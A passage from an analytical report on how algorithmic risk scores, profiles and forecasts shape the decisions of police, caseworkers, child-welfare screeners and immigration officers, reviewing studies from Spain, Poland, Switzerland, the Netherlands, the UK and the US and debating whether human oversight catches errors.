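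The 2019 revision offers a rough way to estimate the formula's influence on officers. If the revised formula placed many more women at high risk, and officers accepted about 95 per cent of results both before and after the change, then their final ratings probably moved with the formula. That would be evidence of influence, because the women coming to police stations are unlikely to have changed so much at the same time. Making this estimate requires a reliable acceptance rate from after 2019, broken down by risk level. Officers could accept 95 per cent of all results and still frequently override high-risk ones, if those are a small share of the total.

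A police override rate also doesn't measure the score's effect on prosecutors and judges, who receive it from officers. In February 2018, a woman in Castellón reported her husband's threats, and the police rated the risk as low. She asked a judge to stop him from seeing their two daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of that rating. He killed both girls seven months later. The judge might have refused without the rating, but a count of police overrides would not include the judge's decision either way.

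### Poland's three profiles

Polish employment offices used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*). A clerk asked the jobseeker questions that sounded open-ended but had fixed answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society. An algorithm then placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

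In the Polish government's evaluation, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The profile still affected what staff could offer, and people in the third profile were less likely to get help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that profiling excluded many unemployed people from labour market programmes and took away their right of appeal.

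A low override rate in such a system would be poor evidence that clerks trusted the profile, since a clerk can think a profile is nonsense and still have to work within it. The tool could greatly change who got help even if it didn't change what clerks believed. To measure its effect on who got help, researchers would need to know what clerks would have offered people in the third profile if the rules had let them choose.

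The Human Rights Commissioner referred the tool to the Constitutional Court, mainly because the act of parliament should have set out which data the tool used, and the government decided to scrap it.

### A score that only morning teams could see

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that receives reports of child abuse and neglect through a hotline. A supervisor handles emergencies at once and sends most other reports to a screening team of a facilitator and up to three caseworkers. The team discusses up to four reports in an hour-long meeting. It can close a report or "screen it in", which means either sending the family to an informal assessment or ordering a formal investigation. A formal investigation is the most serious option, because a confirmed allegation usually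 puts the perpetrator on a state register and may bar them from certain jobs.

On 16 December 2021 the county gave its facilitators a risk score from 1 to 20, shown with a colour from green to red and one of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The model estimates the probability that the child will leave home because of maltreatment within two years. It uses 460 facts from the county's records, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's history with child welfare services. By design, it does not use the report that the team has met to discuss. The county told facilitators to treat the score as additional information and otherwise to deliberate as before, so the tool was close to purely advisory.

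Because of a technical limitation, the software could display the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones, so the afternoon decisions show roughly what the same agency did without the score. Haim and Vaithianathan collected 129,479 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each pairing one child with one report. They conclude that the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk cases and to send more of the cases they did screen in to the informal track. It had no such effect on high-risk cases, and the effects were small and faded with time.

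The direction of these findings is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than 130,000 records would suggest. The main regressions use between 6,845 and 22,804 of them. The abstract describes the method as difference-in-differences, but the paper's discussion of limitations says this design was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept the researchers from telling which earlier sessions took place in the morning. The design would have subtracted the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before the score was introduced from the gap afterwards, which would have removed any existing difference, such as morning teams always having been stricter.

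The missing subtraction matters a great deal because the morning and afternoon sessions received different kinds of reports from different people. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was 11 in both. Given the differences between sessions, this raw gap is weak evidence that the score made teams open more cases. The regressions, which use other sets of records and in some versions adjust for such differences, show a small decrease.

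Results also depend on whether the score counts as present when a team could see it or only when the facilitator looked at it. Facilitators consulted it in 4,424 of the 12,243 records from after the launch (36 per cent), or about three quarters of the morning records if they consulted it only in the mornings. Facilitators choose when to look and may do so in the cases they find hard, a problem that comparing sessions by availability avoids. In the 12,243 records, teams screened in 46 per cent of cases when the facilitator consulted the score and 39 per cent when not. But in the smaller sample used for the regressions, the screen-in rate was 6.3 percentage points lower when the facilitator consulted the score, before any adjustment.

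The table below adds up the coefficients in the paper's fullest models to show the estimated change for each risk label, in percentage points.

| Risk label | Screened in, score available | Screened in, score consulted | Formal investigation, score available | Formal investigation, score consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 | +1.2 | +6.2 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
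| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 | −0.6 | +5.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 | +7.1 | +5.7 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 | +3.0 | +0.6 |

Many of the underlying estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so no single figure deserves much weight. Both measures suggest that teams screened in somewhat fewer cases with the three lower labels, but they give conflicting results for high-risk cases. The evidence that the score moved low-risk families to the gentler track is weak. For families labelled "very low", consulting the score was associated with more formal investigations and, in the same model, 8 points fewer informal assessments. For families labelled "low", the estimates show a shift in the intended direction, but the drop in formal investigations shrinks from 16 points to about 1 as the researchers add adjustments.

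Haim and Vaithianathan also tested the colours separately. A family just below the cut-off between orange and red has almost the same estimated risk as one just above it, so a jump in decisions at that point probably comes from the label. They found no jump at most cut-offs, but moving from orange to red raised the rates of screening in and formal investigation, even though the county had never said what a red score should lead to. Moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced screening in. If the red result is real, the teams were influenced by the people who chose the cut-off as well as by those who built the model.

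The fading is hard to interpret. The paper's regression tables do not break the effect down by period, so they don't show how fast it declined. Facilitators consulted the score more as time went on. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams may have learned to disregard the score or absorbed its lessons, or that its accuracy may have declined. The first two explanations have opposite implications for discretion. Teams changed membership from session to session, so caseworkers who learned from the score in the morning would have applied those lessons in the afternoon too. The gap between sessions would then close while the tool's influence persisted or grew. Elsewhere they play down such learning during the study period because staff saw too few scores to extrapolate from them, which also makes it a less likely reason for the fading.

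Vaithianathan has a professional interest in tools of this kind. She wrote the methodology report, published by her own research centre, for a similar child welfare tool in Douglas County. That interest is no reason to dismiss the paper, whose main finding is that the tool had fairly little effect, but it is relevant to the paper's suggestion that agencies consider ways to make staff rely more on such scores.

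### What Swiss caseworkers did with a forecast

An experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg gives a cleaner measurement, although it dates from October 2013 to February 2014. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) examines the effects of employment offices giving caseworkers a forecast of how many days each new jobseeker would be out of work. The canton wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

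After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded details such as the jobseeker's motivation and the quality of their applications, along with her own estimate of how long they would be unemployed. The model combined her answers with administrative data to produce a forecast, which the software then showed her on a coloured "barometer" in a randomly selected half of the cases. The experiment covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers, each of whom had some cases with a forecast and some without. This design removes the main weakness of the American study, because a strict caseworker was equally strict in both groups.

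On average, showing caseworkers the forecast barely changed their decisions. It raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Caseworkers did not noticeably change how often they imposed sanctions, assigned people to programmes or required more job applications. From these averages alone, an evaluator would have concluded that caseworkers ignored the tool.

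The average combined increases and decreases. When the forecast was 90 days or less, showing it raised the chance of a second meeting by about 6 points, or about 13 points if the caseworker had also expected a short spell. But when the caseworker's and the model's forecasts were both between 91 and 180 days, showing the model's forecast reduced the chance by 7 points. Caseworkers were giving more attention to the people who seemed to need it least, the reverse of what the canton wanted. Swiss guidelines recommended meeting people who were easy to place at least every two months, so the guidelines don't explain these early second meetings.

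Jobseekers with short forecasts also left unemployment faster when the caseworker saw the forecast. The share who had found work within three months was about 7 percentage points higher, but the twelve-month estimate is too imprecise to be sure of a difference. The extra meetings may have helped these jobseekers find work, or may have led them to accept lower pay. They do seem to have lowered the wage they would accept, though that estimate is also imprecise.

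The forecasts were very poor. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 per cent. Officials therefore changed what they did in response to a number that was worse than their own guess. This is understandable, since they had no way of knowing how accurate it was, but it shows that a tool's influence on officials is not evidence that they should rely on it.

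Arni and Körtner explain the pattern by blame. Swiss supervisors monitor how long people stay unemployed and discuss results with caseworkers. Without a forecast, a caseworker whose client is still unemployed after six months can say that it was a difficult case. If the forecast was 60 days, the excuse is less convincing. In the simplest version of their model, a caseworker expects a client to be unemployed for *b* days without extra effort, and effort *e*, between 0 and 1, cuts this to *b*(1 − *e*). Her supervisor tolerates a spell of up to κ*p* days, where *p* is the forecast and κ is a measure of leniency. She avoids blame if *b*(1 − *e*) is no more than κ*p*, so she needs effort of at least:

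*e* = 1 − κ*p*/*b*

With κ equal to 1 and an expected spell of 100 days, a caseworker needs effort of 0.2 to meet a forecast of 80 days and 0.5 to meet one of 50 days, so a shorter forecast puts more pressure on her. In a second version of the model, the length of the spell depends partly on luck. Extra effort is then worth most when the target is achievable, because a caseworker who expects a client to take a year gains little by trying to meet a 60-day forecast. This would explain why the response was strongest when the caseworker also expected a short spell.

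A more familiar explanation is cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy clients because those clients make their results look good. But cream-skimming should also appear in cases without a forecast, and in those cases caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. The blame explanation assumes that supervisors saw the forecasts and judged results against them, but the experiment never varied whether they could. A caseworker might also have read a short forecast as a sign that one more meeting would be enough to get this person a job. Separating that explanation from blame would take another trial in which only the caseworker sees the forecast.

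It is also unclear how much the forecast changed caseworkers' judgments rather than their schedules. The researchers asked for a second estimate about three months later but got one in only 37 per cent of cases, and by then caseworkers had learned a lot from the clients themselves. The estimates had changed only slightly more in the group with forecasts.

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports an earlier Swiss trial of software that predicted how each jobseeker would do in various programmes and suggested the best one. Caseworkers kept full discretion over the choice and largely ignored the suggestions. The Fribourg barometer did have an effect, even though it only gave caseworkers a number, so more directive output evidently doesn't always have more influence.

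### What separates strong from weak influence

How far officials' decisions move does not seem to depend mainly on the model's accuracy. Teams in the American county barely responded to a model that was reasonably good at its task. When comparing a child who later left home with one who did not, it gives the first the higher score about 76 per cent of the time. Caseworkers in Fribourg rearranged their meetings around a model that was nearly useless.

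What happens after the output appears is probably more important. In Poland the profile determined what help a person could apply for, and in Spain each risk level came with its own protective measures. Those consequences took effect if the official did nothing further. In the American county the score had no set consequence, and the team had to choose an action whatever the colour. The Fribourg forecast had no formal consequence either, but caseworkers may have expected to be judged against it later. If so, an output can strongly influence an official without any rule behind it, as long as she thinks her supervisor will compare it with what she did or with how the case turned out.

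How far officials follow the output also depends on what else they know. The county's teams met to discuss the new allegation, which the model ignored, so it would have been strange for them to defer to its score. The Spanish officer has already entered much of what she knows into the form, so she has less reason to depart from the result. That explains high agreement but, as the two offices show, doesn't prove high influence.

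These comparisons are suggestive at best. The four tools differ in country, task and decade, and only the American and Fribourg studies try to compare decisions with and without the output. Influence looks strongest in Spain and Poland, where there is no such comparison. Child protection scores do not always have weak influence, since Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which a similar tool reduced injuries to children.

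If consequences and oversight do matter more than the model, an agency can turn a score's weak influence into a strong one without changing the model. Haim and Vaithianathan propose something like this for agencies whose staff make little use of the score. Every case rated high or very high would be screened in by default, and a team that wanted to close one would have to override the default and give its reasons. The county could still call the score an additional piece of information, but if a team ran out of its fifteen minutes without deciding, the case would go to an investigation or an assessment.

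## Can officials tell when the output is wrong?

An output can influence many decisions without doing harm, as long as officials set it aside when it is wrong. The Fribourg caseworkers failed to set aside their poor forecasts. Yet agencies often defend advisory tools by saying that a person will catch the mistakes.

An official can detect mistakes if she overrides wrong outputs more often than right ones. An official who overrides 30 per cent of each is sceptical, but she is not telling them apart. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) calls the goal appropriate reliance, which is "neither stubbornly rejecting, nor complacently accepting" a recommendation.

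### Automation bias and selective adherence

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two mistakes that automation bias can produce. In an omission error, an official fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a hotline worker might close a report of neglect without opening the family's file because the score is only 3. In a commission error, an official acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The worker might send an investigator to a family with a score of 19 although the file shows that the earlier reports concerned a different household.

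In selective adherence, the official does think about the case, but she has a view before she sees the output. She accepts the output if it supports that view and finds reasons to doubt it if it doesn't. For example, a benefits officer who believes that self-employed people hide income will accept a high fraud score for a self-employed plumber but question the same score for a retired teacher.

Each of these mechanisms would lead officials to respond differently to a wrong score, as would algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The table shows each in its pure form.

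| The official | Right output, fits her view | Right output, contradicts her view | Wrong output, fits her view | Wrong output, contradicts her view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has automation bias | follows | follows | follows | follows |
| adheres selectively | follows | overrides | follows | overrides |
| has algorithm aversion | overrides | overrides | overrides | overrides |
| detects errors | follows | follows | overrides | overrides |

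An official who overrides a wrong score that contradicts her view may have spotted the error, or she may just trust herself more than the tool. To find out which, researchers also have to see how she responds to a correct score that contradicts her view and a wrong one that agrees with it. Few experiments vary both whether the score is correct and whether it matches the official's view.

Selective adherence can also help officials catch errors. An official whose views come from years of home visits and are mostly sound will reject many wrong scores because they clash with what she knows, but if her views come from prejudice, she will reject correct scores.

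The task probably affects which failure is more common. De-Arteaga and her co-authors note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit, where there is a fact to discover. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where any prediction will sometimes fail. Most tools that public agencies use on jobseekers and families make forecasts, so findings from aviation may not apply to them.

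### Experiments with civil servants, police officers and recruiters

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both mechanisms in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In a first study of 605 citizens, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result was the same in a second study of 904 citizens, which also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants in that study were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

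The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last.

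Their test of automation bias asks whether people defer *more* to a machine than to a human expert, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the term. Someone who accepts every prediction from either source would show no automation bias on this measure, but would still miss the errors.

*'Just like I thought'*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers responded to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. About 400 officers were invited, and 124 completed at least one scenario. In each, officers chose which of two positions to take to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one. Interviews with other officers had established which position would seem right to a professional. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system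 recommended this position to some officers and the less intuitive one to others, with or without an explanation.

The officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, the average was 5.26 when the system agreed with professional intuition and 4.73 when it did not. The difference was statistically significant across all 294 completed scenarios. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28 per cent higher odds of following the recommendation, although the estimate is only just distinguishable from no effect.

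Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Even recommendations that contradicted officers' views scored above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment also can't show whether officers detect errors, because the robbers were imaginary and neither position was the correct answer. An officer who rejected the counterintuitive position may have been rejecting good advice. The researchers could have estimated the recommendations' influence by using a group that received none, but they left that group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

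The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on a different kind of error. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professional's pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done.

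About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both groups with a model which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. They followed neither very closely, choosing an applicant graded two points higher than the other only about 55 per cent of the time. Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the fair model showed no such preference and those using the other model discriminated against women.

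The data support the conclusion that human oversight did not remove discrimination, which is more modest than the inference in EU Policy Lab's (2025) summary of the study that oversight may even perpetuate it. The professionals did override the fair model to suit their own preferences, as Gaudeul and colleagues write, but those preferences affected their choices just as strongly when they had a generic model or none. Under selective adherence, people would rely on the model most when it agreed with them, but here the model's bias and the person's bias seem to have simply added up.

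These were private-sector staff, and they had a financial reason to follow the generic model, which was more accurate by the researchers' own measure (just over 91 per cent, against 84.5 per cent for the fair one). A discriminatory output can therefore be an accurate prediction, and an overseer who looks only for inaccurate ones will let it through. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose among equally qualified candidates and tended to mirror the simulated AI's racial bias. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was a mistake, and an overseer could detect the bias only by counting many choices together.

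### How people fit an output into their reasoning

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants and asked them to think aloud while repeating part of the task. The professionals said they could judge an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities better than an AI could, and were more willing to let it analyse data than guide a decision. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

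Thirteen volunteers from banks and personnel departments provide limited evidence about caseworkers. But Selten and colleagues cite case studies in which public officials similarly weighed an output against their own knowledge, which they trusted heavily.

An official can also trust a score and still decide against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a hotline worker has to consider more than the risk of future harm. She also considers what the caller said, whether another investigation has just ended, and how many investigators are available. She might accept that a family's long-term risk is high and close the report anyway, because the caller described nothing an investigator could act on. Such an override does not mean she thinks the score is wrong, so the number of overrides, even among wrong scores, is only a rough measure of how many errors officials notice.

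### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Many laws and policies rely on officials to notice errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals of controversial American risk tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant.

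Green first claims that people cannot do what these documents ask of them. Rules against solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy with a token human, although the *SCHUFA* ruling has since made that harder in the EU. Rules that preserve discretion assume that officials will use it well, but Green cites evidence that they often use it badly, disagreeing with the algorithm in the wrong cases. Police in London deferred too much to a live facial recognition system, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges defer too little. They frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

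The documents that ask for meaningful involvement do not define it, but Green finds three requirements in them: officials must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on its output. He argues that each requirement is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to meet.

The second claim follows from the first. If a policy permits a tool because a person is supposed to oversee it, but that person can't, agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend on their merits. The policy also lets the agency and the vendor blame the caseworker for not catching a flawed score that leads to a bad decision. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has written that its screening tool has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects", citing workers' willingness to use their own discretion.

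Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and respects fundamental rights. It would also have to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm.

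This puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it is hard to show that oversight works before there is a tool to oversee. The agency could run trials in which staff handle realistic cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, but people may behave differently when no real child or claimant is involved. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by experimenters in The Parliament Magazine, argues that the law should require tests of roughly this kind. Public approval could also become a formality, though a published justification would at least give critics something to dispute.

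Green's first claim is also stronger than his evidence as a whole supports. He briefly acknowledges one field study, of the same Allegheny County tool, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

### The hotline that displayed wrong scores

Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016. Workers on the child welfare hotline decide which calls to "screen in" for investigation, and the tool gives them a score from 1 to 20. For each child on the call, two models estimate the probability of removal from home and of another report, and the worker sees the highest score. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", although the worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

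The county later discovered a fault that had made the software miscalculate some inputs. Database queries had returned zero for facts that were in the records. Many scores were right or nearly right, but others were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, up to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and some others.

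No ethics board would let researchers show false scores to hotline workers on purpose, so the fault provided a rare test. The main results were:

- Workers screened in 66 per cent of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. In other words, they overrode 34 per cent of the labels overall and 43 per cent of the wrong ones. The first figure includes the wrong labels, so the gap between right and wrong ones must be somewhat larger than 9 points.
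- Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent if the true score was higher and around 30 per cent otherwise.
- Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.
- When the score was too high, workers clearly corrected for it only in the highest band.

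Workers overrode the score more often when it was wrong. Throughout, they could hear or read the allegation and open the county's records on the family, including its history with child welfare services and the criminal justice system. The fault had not affected those records, so a worker who saw a score of 6 and then found several earlier investigations in the file had good reason to ignore the score.

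The worker may not have noticed any fault. A worwho barely looked at the score and decided from the records would produce the same pattern, because the correct score summarises those records. De-Arteaga and her co-authors reply that workers did use the tool. The share of all calls screened in stayed at about 45 per cent after the launch, but among calls that deserved the mandatory label it rose from 58 to 71 per cent. This is a before-and-after comparison, and it is hard to reconcile with the third result above. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, it is not clear why the launch would have raised their rate. Perhaps the tool taught workers which parts of a family's history to look for, and they then did so whatever the score was.

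The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the one the model would have produced with the right inputs. Workers might catch missing data and still accept a correctly calculated score that is badly mistaken about a child. Some of the mismatches arose because facts changed after the call, for instance when a different person was later identified as the perpetrator, though De-Arteaga and her co-authors think these mismatches affected the scores less.

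Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The fault may explain part of this, since anyone who opens the file can easily notice a missing history, while the reason for an inflated score is harder to see. Caution may explain the rest, because a hotline worker has more to fear from a missed case of abuse than from an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite a study that found a similar imbalance in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences.

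There was little sign that race affected which labels the hotline workers accepted. After the launch, the share of calls screened in fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share screened in rose for both groups.

The results weaken Green's first claim but don't overturn it. Hotline workers did better than his general account of officials would predict, but more than half of the families who got the mandatory label by mistake were still investigated, though some of them would have been investigated anyway. His second claim holds in a weaker form. The county had some basis for saying that its workers' discretion protects families, but the protection is partial, and the evidence for it came from an accident after the tool was in use.

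### Do explanations and training help?

Officials might catch more errors if the tool explained its recommendations, and several of the policies that Green surveyed call for explanations, but the experiments with police are discouraging. In the Dutch study, an explanation raised average trust in counterintuitive recommendations from 4.73 to 4.98 but did not change trust in intuitive ones, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system among retired police officers and lay users. No version led to appropriate trust. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust in the system without improving their decisions, and officials in that position are worse placed to catch errors than before.

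The content of an explanation probably matters. The Dutch officers read that the system chose a position because robbers often flee by motorway, which is an argument for the recommendation but gives the officer nothing to check. The hotline tool gave no explanation, so workers who wanted to know why a score was high had to look for themselves. If it had listed its inputs, they might have seen a zero next to "previous investigations" for a family they knew well, and the fault might have been found sooner. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also suggest that workers might have trusted the list, stopped opening the records and missed more.

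There is less evidence on training, even though the Austrian court counted it among the safeguards for AMAS. The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination, a very short form of training, had no apparent effect on how readily people followed the model. People can't work out which outputs to reject, or how much to correct them, just from being told that a tool is biased.

Practice with the tool does not seem to be enough either. In experiments described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It is unclear whether officials rely on a tool more as the years pass. Selten and colleagues observe that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, so it may not have developed in public agencies yet. In the American county with the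 morning and afternoon teams, the score's effect faded with time, while the rise in Allegheny County's mandatory cases persisted at least until the end of 2017. In Estonia, newer counsellors were more likely than experienced ones to use the first version of OTT, which suggests that reliance could grow as experienced staff retire, even if no individual changes her habits.

### What officials need in order to catch errors

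The hotline workers had a second source for the facts that went into the score, and the training to read it. An official without such a source can only compare the output with her general beliefs, which is how selective adherence begins. The Dutch officers had only a map and their experience of how robbers behave.

Even a good second source exposes only certain errors. It can show an official that a score omits a record, relies on a report about another family, or reflects circumstances that have since changed, but not that the model overstates everyone's risk by a fifth. If Estonia's OTT gives a jobseeker a 36 per cent chance of finding work and the true figure is 50, nothing the client says in a meeting will reveal the error. Whether the client then finds work won't reveal it either, because both outcomes are compatible with both figures. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case,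 because it shows up in the average treatment of a group. An official who reviews cases one at a time is badly placed to find these errors, however conscientious she is, so the agency has to look for them in its pooled records.

Being answerable for a decision may also help, because officials who have to justify their decisions will read the file more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and other work in which complex tasks and time pressure increased it. But the Fribourg experiment suggests that accountability can backfire if supervisors judge staff against the output, since staff who have to justify disagreeing with it have a reason to agree.

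The hotline workers had also learned to screen calls before there was a score. De-Arteaga and her co-authors ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data, which end 17 months after it. Workers who joined later have seen a score on nearly every call they have handled, and may never have had to decide from the records alone. The county could find out by hiding the score from new staff for their first few months, or on a random sample of calls, and comparing how they read similar files.

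## How do office rules and software narrow the choice?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could override even a "mandatory" label. Elsewhere, an official may have full authority to disagree with a tool, but her agency may organise the work so that disagreeing is slow or risky. The agency may require more work to reject the tool's advice than to accept it, or leave a lawful option off the screen. It may use a model to choose which cases reach her, or give her a drafted summary to read in place of the file. She keeps her formal discretion in all these cases, so a court that looks only at the written rules may find nothing wrong.

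### Unequal effort in IPIC

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case its immigration enforcement staff should take up next and what action to consider. The department described the system to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection and freedom of information law and included much of the description in its *Decision notice* (2024). IPIC uses rules that the department developed itself rather than a trained model. Each rule finds records that meet certain conditions and attaches a recommended action. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and a caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

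Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group's account of documents it spent a year requesting, describes two ways in which accepting a tool's recommendation is easier than rejecting it. A caseworker has to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. She also has more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, which favours the tool's recommendation. Privacy International argues that staff facing heavy backlogs and targets will simply approve what the tool recommends.

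The Home Office replies that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It adds that accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The recommendation is therefore not a default, and accepting it takes some work. But a caseworker who enters an action has moved a case forward, while one who writes out a reason for doing nothing probably has little progress to show.

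The Information Commissioner read the unredacted user guides and accepted the department's description. However, he was deciding whether the department could withhold passages that might help people evade immigration control, so he did not need to establish how caseworkers use IPIC in practice. His notice includes no figure for rejections. The department checks its data and rules each year on a random sample, which could reveal a faulty rule but might not reveal that staff had stopped reading the cases.

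It is also unclear what IPIC recommends. According to Privacy International, the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, EU Settlement Scheme cases and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office says IPIC advises only on which case to work on next, not on whether to grant an application or bail. Both could be right if, for example, IPIC suggests reviewing someone's bail conditions but not what the new conditions should be. The caseworker would then have considerable discretion over the result, though less over whose conditions are reviewed.

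Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" to encourage officials to accept recommendations, both in IPIC and in a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. There is no public sign of a ruling or of a change to the duty to explain rejections. No one has published a measurement of how much that duty affects how often caseworkers reject recommendations. The Home Office could measure this by dropping the duty for a random half of recommendations and comparing the rejection rates.

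### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can either detain or release many of the people it arrests while their deportation cases proceed. For about 15 years it has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise its officers on that decision. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm and publish how it worked. They report that ICE detains more than 350,000 people a year.

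The software could originally recommend four things: release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The court's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a New York class action (CounselStack; also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*), recounts the detainees' allegations that ICE began changing the software in 2015 so that it could no longer recommend release on bond. They alleged that in mid-2017 the agency also removed release without bond, leaving detention as the only substantive recommendation.

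Until 2017, an officer could release a low-risk person by following the software's recommendation. Afterwards, she could still lawfully do so, but only by departing from the recommendation or referring the decision to a supervisor. According to a complaint by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), ICE's New York office effectively treated recommendations to detain as binding, and supervisors there almost always ordered detention in the cases that officers referred to them.

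Removing an option from the software's recommendations also makes an override rate harder to interpret. Suppose the software can no longer recommend release, but an officer releases the same ten people she would have released before. She now appears to disagree with the software in cases where she used to agree with it. An agency could cite the higher override rate as proof that its staff think independently, although only the software's options changed.

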